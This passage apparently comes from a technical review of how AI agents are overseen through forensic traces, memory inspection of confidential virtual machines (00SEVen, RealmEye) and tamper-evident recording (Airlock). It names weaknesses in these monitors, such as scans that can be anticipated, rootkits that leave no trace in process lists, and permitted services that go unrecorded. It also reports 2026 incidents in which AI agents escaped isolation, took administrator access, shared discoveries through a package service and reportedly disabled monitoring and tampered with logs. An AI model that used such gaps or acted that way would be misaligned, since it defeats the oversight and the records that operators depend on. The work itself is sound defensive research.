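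*Agentic process evidence* (2026) recommends that a session log contain the prompts, reasoning, replies and tool calls, with each call's arguments and results. It also provides for links to a parent session and to the session's outputs, such as a change to a code repository. With these links, an overseer would not have to match a script to its session by timestamps.

OpenClaw's separate audit record contains much less. It shows who acted, in what order and with what outcome, but according to the documentation it never stores prompts, arguments or filenames. This protects users' privacy, but it also means an investigator couldn't use the audit record to explain the photograph script. The documentation also warns that "absence of a row proves nothing".

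### Limits and later studies

Gruber and Hilgert examined one AI agent on one operating system, with a limited set of actions. They excluded memory and network traffic, and they didn't test how long the traces last. Repeating an action under the same conditions didn't always produce the same traces. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same, while the reasoning, choice of tools and memory entries varied. An overseer therefore can't conclude from one missing expected trace that an AI agent didn't receive a request.

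The details of their file map are already out of date. They found each session's transcript in its own text file, but OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* now describes those files as legacy, with sessions and transcripts stored in one database per AI agent. Nous Research's *Session Storage* describes a similar change for Hermes, another AI agent. An investigator who compares two disk images of such a system may see only that the database changed, and must open both copies to find out how. An operator can avoid surprises by keeping the workspace's image on one version of OpenClaw and checking the file map before each upgrade.

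Gruber and Hilgert tested whether the five planes apply more widely by comparing them with published lists of traces from the ChatGPT mobile app and AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of AI agents. Every AI-related trace fitted one of the planes. This is fairly weak support, because the planes are broad and the comparison relied on other researchers' lists. For AutoGen, the planes for reasoning and actions were empty, partly because the earlier study hadn't looked for such evidence.

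Nobody appears to have published a hands-on test of the five planes on other AI agents. The closest work is a series by the security company Intrinsec on the traces left by individual coding agents. *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 01* covers OpenCode, a second article covers OpenAI's Codex, and *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 03* covers Claude Code. Codex, like OpenClaw, keeps its files in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, which at least suggests that investigators will find comparable traces in other agents.

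Two later papers place the OpenClaw study in a wider framework. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, classify investigations by what the investigator can reach. They regard the study as a detailed account of one system examined with "grey-box" access, where the investigator can see logs, prompts and tool calls but not the model's weights or training data. An overseer of a workspace that uses a commercial model would usually have the same access.

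In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) examined which questions about AI systems investigators can already answer. They judge that established techniques are enough to work out what an AI system did. They treat the cause of an action as a separate question, and expect it to come up more often as AI systems become more autonomous and their output depends less directly on a particular request.

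## Reading or recording machines whose memory is protected

Gruber and Hilgert could copy OpenClaw's disk because they ran the virtual machine themselves. An overseer who depends on a cloud company's host may not have that access. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor protects the guest's memory and registers even from the hypervisor, so an observer on the host can't read the memory of an AI agent's workspace. Some researchers have tried to get around this by putting an inspector where the protection doesn't apply, and others by recording the workspace's file and network operations instead of reading its memory.

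### How the processor keeps the host out

The staff of a cloud company, or an intruder who has taken over one of its hosts, can normally read all of a guest's memory. Some customers won't accept this, and regulators may not allow them to. *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) gives finance and health as examples. *RealmEye* adds companies that run language models on rented machines and want to protect the model's weights and the users' prompts.

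AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts each guest's private memory with its own key, which stays in the hardware, and blocks changes to that memory from outside the guest. When the guest stops running, the processor saves its registers in protected memory too. Arm's version, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), also encrypts memory, but relies mainly on a table that assigns every page to one of four "worlds". The hardware checks this table at each access, and the hypervisor is in a different world from the confidential guests. Both versions offer attestation, a report from the hardware that lets the owner check remotely which software the guest started with, but not whether that software has been compromised since.

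Memory protection defeats ordinary introspection because the hypervisor can't get readable memory or registers, and the owner would have no reason to believe a hypervisor that claimed to have inspected them. A snapshot that the host saves in the usual way would presumably be useless for memory forensics. Google's scanner excludes confidential machines for this reason, and a separate card such as NVIDIA's would probably fail too, because the protection also applies to devices. The protection doesn't cover the disk, which the owner has to encrypt separately, so an overseer on the host might still be able to read an unencrypted disk.

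The protection works only against outsiders. An intruder who gets in through a network service or a tampered software package can still take over the guest's kernel, and a security program inside the guest is then no safer than on any other machine. The AI agent that the overseer wants to watch runs inside the guest from the start, so a confidential machine shields it from observation unless the owner adds some other form of oversight.

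### An inspector inside the guest

Schwarz and Rossow's 00SEVen restores introspection on AMD processors by putting the inspector in the guest and protecting it from the guest's own kernel. SEV-SNP divides a guest into four privilege levels. Software at level 0 can access all of the guest's memory and decide what the other levels may access. 00SEVen runs a small inspector at level 0 and moves the guest's operating system to level 1, so even a rootkit in the kernel can't read or change the inspector.

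An inspection works as follows:

1. The owner's computer connects to the inspector through the hypervisor, which forwards encrypted messages that it can't read.
2. The owner checks an attestation report, which shows that the connection leads to the level 0 inspector in the right guest and not to an impostor.
3. The inspector asks the hypervisor to stop the guest's operating system. It then changes a setting in the saved state of each virtual processor so that the hardware refuses to run level 1 again until the inspector allows it.
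4. The owner's computer requests individual pages of memory or register values, and works out what they mean.
5. The inspector unlocks the operating system, which continues where it stopped.

If the hypervisor ignores the request in step 3, the change to the saved state fails and the analysis doesn't proceed, so the owner notices. The owner has to trust the processor, AMD's protection and about 13,300 lines of code at level 0. The data stays secret even if the owner can't trust the hypervisor or the guest's kernel, although the kernel's records can be false. 00SEVen works with LibVMI, the library that grew out of XenAccess, so analysts can also use Volatility with it.

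Schwarz and Rossow timed ten checks, including listing processes, kernel modules and open files. With the owner's computer on the same local network, median times ranged from 69 to 204 milliseconds. Ordinary introspection of an unprotected guest took 68 to 151 milliseconds. Checks for four real rootkits took between 131 and 282 milliseconds. A model usually takes longer than that to choose its next action, so an overseer could run several checks between steps. When nobody is inspecting the guest, 00SEVen adds no work to it.

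Copying all the memory would be much slower. Reading one page over an encrypted connection took 0.16 milliseconds, even with both programs on the same server. At that rate, copying the 4.2 million pages of a 16 GiB workspace would take about 11 minutes. 00SEVen is therefore better suited to an overseer who knows what to look for than to one who wants a complete snapshot to re-examine later.

Two of 00SEVen's tests seem particularly relevant to AI agents. The inspector can find the process behind a suspicious network connection, which took 122 milliseconds in total. An owner can also check the process list to see whether a security program has stopped. 00SEVen can trap attempts to change chosen pages of memory, such as the system call table, but a remote computer took between 1 and 45 milliseconds to handle one attempt, compared with 13 microseconds for ordinary introspection. This delay is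 acceptable only for pages that rarely change.

The main weakness is that the hypervisor decides when the inspector runs, so it could delay an inspection and warn an intruder in the guest to remove the evidence first. Long delays would look suspicious, but short ones could pass for network delays. Schwarz and Rossow exclude this case by assuming that the intruder and whoever controls the host are different parties who don't cooperate. Even without the hypervisor's help, software in the guest might notice an approaching inspection by constantly watching the memory that the inspector shares with the hypervisor.

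### An inspector in the firmware

*RealmEye* puts the inspector in the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the trusted firmware that manages Arm's confidential guests, because Arm's design has no privilege levels inside a guest that could protect an inspector. The guest needs no changes. The RMM can already read the guest's memory and registers, and the guest's owner has to trust it anyway.

The hypervisor has to call the RMM each time it runs the guest. *RealmEye* scans during that call, before the guest continues, so the guest is frozen throughout. But the call starts only one virtual processor, so in a guest with several, the others would also have to be stopped for a consistent reading.

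An owner can request a scan through the hypervisor, but the request reveals when the scan will happen. In periodic mode, the RMM sets the times itself, and the hypervisor can't predict which call will include a scan. It therefore can't give advance warning of one, as it could under 00SEVen. A hostile hypervisor could still refuse to run the guest, but this would also stop the AI agent.

Protecting the inspector doesn't solve the strong semantic gap problem, so *RealmEye* goes too far when it describes its results as trustworthy even if a rootkit fully controls the guest's kernel. Its process check follows the kernel's own list of processes, and the only rootkit in the tests was Diamorphine, which leaves that list intact and falsifies only what programs in the guest can see. The check found the process that Diamorphine had hidden, and a second check found the altered system calls. A rootkit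 that removes a process from the kernel's list, like two of those in Fu and Lin's tests, would probably escape the process check.

The cycle counts come from a simulator because no commercial processor supported CCA yet. Listing 50 processes took about 1.16 million cycles. Each process needs five address translations of 4,523 cycles each, or about 1.13 million cycles for all 50, so an operator could estimate fairly accurately how many cycles a workspace with more processes would need. The system call check took 192 million cycles, about 166 times as many, because the RMM has to search for the table instead of accepting its address from outside. The simulator doesn't model the processor's caches, so the counts indicate which operations are slow but not how long they would take on a real machine.

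| | 00SEVen | *RealmEye* |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | AMD, already common in clouds | Arm with CCA, not yet on sale when tested |
| Location of the inspector | Protected level inside the guest | Firmware outside the guest |
| What the owner must trust | Processor and level 0 software | Processor and firmware |
| What the inspector can read | All of the guest operating system's memory, and its registers | The guest's memory and registers |
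| Pausing | Yes, by locking the operating system | Yes, because scans run before the guest resumes |
| Can the hypervisor anticipate a scan? | Yes | Not in periodic mode |
| Measured cost | 69–204 ms per check, over a network | 1.16 million simulated cycles for 50 processes |

In 00SEVen's design, the external symbol table, which lists addresses in the guest's kernel, stays on the owner's computer. A hostile hypervisor therefore has no chance to alter it in transit, although *RealmEye* also counts such tampering as a risk.

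The two systems also differ in which software interprets data that an intruder may have prepared. In 00SEVen, the owner's computer interprets the guest's records, so a malformed record is most likely to harm a program there. *RealmEye*'s built-in checks interpret records inside the firmware. A serious bug in the RMM could expose every confidential guest on the host, because they all depend on it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had isolated the part of Livewire that interpreted guest records.

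### What the incidents of 2026 mean for an observer on the host

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they first misused a shared internal service for software packages, and later gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* listed "Escaping hardened virtual machines" among the findings of AI agents the company had set to attack its own containment. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* mentions similar reports from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute within a few weeks of the first incident, and says all of these agents were running with reduced safeguards.

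These reports undermine an assumption that has underlain introspection since Livewire, that software in the guest won't reach the host. An AI agent with control of the host could switch off a monitor there, learn when inspections take place or falsify a snapshot. Copies an overseer had already moved elsewhere would still be good evidence, but anything the host produced after the break-in would need support from another source.

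The incidents also weaken 00SEVen's assumption that an intruder in the guest doesn't cooperate with whoever controls the host. That was reasonable for a criminal who had broken into a bank's virtual machine and had no connection with the cloud company. But an AI agent that escapes from its workspace and takes over the host is both the intruder and the one controlling the host. *RealmEye*'s periodic mode is better suited to that situation.

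Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) write in *Airlock* that audits after the recent incidents found AI agents that had also disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. They don't identify the audits or say how often this happened, so their claim is weaker evidence than OpenAI's account of its own systems. If they are right, the risk of edited logs is more than theoretical, and it extends from the workspace to any host the AI agent can reach.

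Much of the evidence in July was on the package service, outside any one workspace. The AI agents had used the service as a message board since May, which let them share discoveries between tasks that were supposed to be separate. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity involving the service's credentials, which led to the investigation. One team had seen some of the activity in late May, but the managers who handled an earlier outage of the service did not know what the activity meant, and a better record alone would not have corrected that.

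NVIDIA recommends controls that are independent of the AI agent and, for high-risk work, records that nobody can change, kept below the boundary that confines the agent. NVIDIA sells products for this purpose, but the incidents support the advice. An observer should run where the agent can't reach it, even if the agent takes over both its own kernel and the host's. The protected level in AMD's guests, Arm's firmware and a second confidential machine all meet this requirement, provided the processor's protection holds.

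### Recording from a second protected machine

Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, published Airlock in November 2026. It puts the AI agent in one confidential machine and a supervisor in another. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk it can use directly. It has to send every file and network request to the supervisor's machine, which allows or blocks the request and records it. Airlock adapts NVIDIA's OpenShell, and the researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw in it.

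They assume that the AI agent may be hostile from the start, may control its own kernel, and may be working with a hostile host. They trust the processor, the firmware (which they had to modify), and everything in the supervisor's machine. That machine runs a full Linux kernel and must handle any request a hostile workspace sends, so the operator has to trust much more code than 00SEVen puts at level 0.

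Suppose the AI agent wants to open a web page over an encrypted connection:

1. A small program in the workspace passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor doesn't trust this program, so taking it over gains the AI agent nothing.
2. The supervisor compares the destination with a list that the user approved in advance.
3. It records the request and sends the record to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones.
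4. When the ledger confirms the entry, the supervisor opens the connection. As in OpenShell, the supervisor itself inserts any password or key that the site requires.

The supervisor carries out file operations immediately, without waiting for the ledger, and sends their records every two seconds. It records each file creation, renaming and deletion separately, but combines the reads and writes for each open file into one record. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so altering or removing a record breaks the chain. If nothing happens for ten seconds, the supervisor sends a short message so that an overseer can tell an idle AI agent from a recorder that has stopped working.

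As long as the supervisor's machine is uncompromised, an AI agent with full control of its own machine can neither prevent nor alter the records. If the agent later takes over the supervisor's machine, the records already in the ledger stay intact, but records made after the takeover can't be trusted. The agent could also suppress records of some minor network requests and of file operations from the last few seconds before the takeover. It could not suppress the record of a new encrypted web connection, because the connection can't open until the ledger has confirmed it. Each ledger entry has a size limit, so during very busy periods the ledger may hold only a hash and a count for some records, and an intruder could then destroy their contents.

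Abdollahi and colleagues support these guarantees by reasoning from Airlock's design. They tested whether Airlock works and how fast it is, but not whether a capable AI agent can break it.

#### Performance

Like *RealmEye*, Airlock needs Arm processors that were not yet available. The researchers measured it on a small development board that imitates CCA in software, and expect better results from real hardware. They gave OpenClaw 12 tasks, six times each:

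| Setup | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| OpenShell in one confidential machine | 85.7 seconds |
| Airlock without the ledger | 91.4 seconds |
| Airlock with the ledger | 95.0 seconds |

The full system therefore made tasks about 11% slower. Most of the ledger's share of that slowdown came from the wait before each new encrypted connection, which averaged 259 milliseconds. A typical task opened between 14 and 15 such connections. Recording files added almost no time, even in a run with 236,000 file requests.

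The overall figure is modest mainly because the AI agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. Excluding time spent on the model and remote tools, Airlock alone added 33%. Data moved between the two machines at less than half the normal speed, and small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took 2.5 times as long. An AI agent that transfers large files or runs a database would probably slow down more than these tasks did.

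#### Exclusions

Abdollahi and colleagues list several things that Airlock doesn't cover:

- the purpose of an action that the policy permits
- misuse of a remote service that the AI agent is allowed to use
- a complete account of what the AI agent's programs computed
- every hidden way of passing information to the host, for example through the timing of operations
- attempts to stop the system from working, and physical attacks on the hardware
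- changes to the stored disk, unless the operator adds separate protection.

Airlock's ledger stores a connection's destination but not its contents, so it can miss misuse of a permitted service. This gap is serious because OpenAI's incident began with AI agents misusing a package service they had permission to use. Airlock would have recorded their connections to the service, but these would have looked much like ordinary requests for packages.

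### What a reading and a record each miss

A snapshot shows what exists in the workspace at one moment, whereas Airlock's record shows the requests the workspace made over time. The table compares the two for some events. The comparison is inferred from how the systems work, because none of these studies tested both on the same machine.

| Event | Reading memory and disk between steps | Airlock's record |
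|---|---|---|
| A program starts, contacts a website and ends within one step | Nothing, unless it leaves traces | The connection and its destination |
| A script appears and disappears within one step | Usually nothing | Its creation and deletion |
| A hidden process runs without using files or the network | The process, if a check covers that way of hiding | Nothing |
| The AI agent saves a script for next week | The script's text | The creation of a file |
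| The AI agent adds a line to its own instructions | The line | A write to the file |
| The AI agent uploads data to a permitted service | Perhaps a local copy of the data | The connection, but not the data |

Recording is better than reading for capturing short-lived activity, and it also preserves the order of events. Reading is better for finding hidden processes and judging what a saved file would do.

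Airlock has a further advantage that its developers don't discuss. The workspace's files are on a disk that belongs to the supervisor's machine, so an overseer there could read them without using introspection or relying on the workspace's kernel. These files would include most staged payloads and persistence mechanisms. The overseer would have to allow for recent changes that the workspace hasn't yet sent to the disk, and couldn't read files that the AI agent had encrypted. Finding a payload that exists only in memory would still require something like *RealmEye*.

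An inspector can also use each kind of evidence to decide what to look for in the other. If the record shows an unexpected connection that is still open, the inspector can look for the process that opened it, as 00SEVen did in its tests. If the inspector finds an unfamiliar script, the record can show when the file first appeared and what the AI agent contacted beforehand. RealmEye and Airlock both modify Arm's RMM, so they might be able to run on one machine, but neither project has tried it.

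### Privacy and the right to inspect

Some customers use confidential machines to keep their cloud provider from seeing their data, so both inspectors give their results only to the machine's owner. When the machine runs an AI agent, the owner is usually the company that operates the agent. That company can oversee its agents on rented machines without revealing anything to the cloud provider. An outside auditor or regulator would need the company's cooperation to see the results, and so would a cloud provider that suspected a customer's AI agent of attacking other systems.

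The operator's access may itself be a problem for the people whose messages and passwords are in the workspace's memory, but how much an inspection reveals depends on its design. *RealmEye*'s built-in scan returns only 16 bytes, which hold the number of processes and a result code. That is enough to report an altered system call table but too little for an investigation. A cautious operator could run such a scan first and read the memory's contents only if it found something.

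Airlock reveals less than a memory snapshot because it doesn't record the contents of files or messages. But the names of files and websites can be private too. Airlock sends its records to a ledger that never deletes anything, so the operator might not be able to remove a user's personal data on request.

In return, Airlock lets outsiders check some claims without seeing the workspace. Its records are tied to an attestation report and to the policy in force, so a third party can verify both. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a booking website that needs to check whether a request comes from an AI agent under known rules. The website could confirm this without reading the agent's memory or files, but its operators would still have to judge whether the rules were strict enough.
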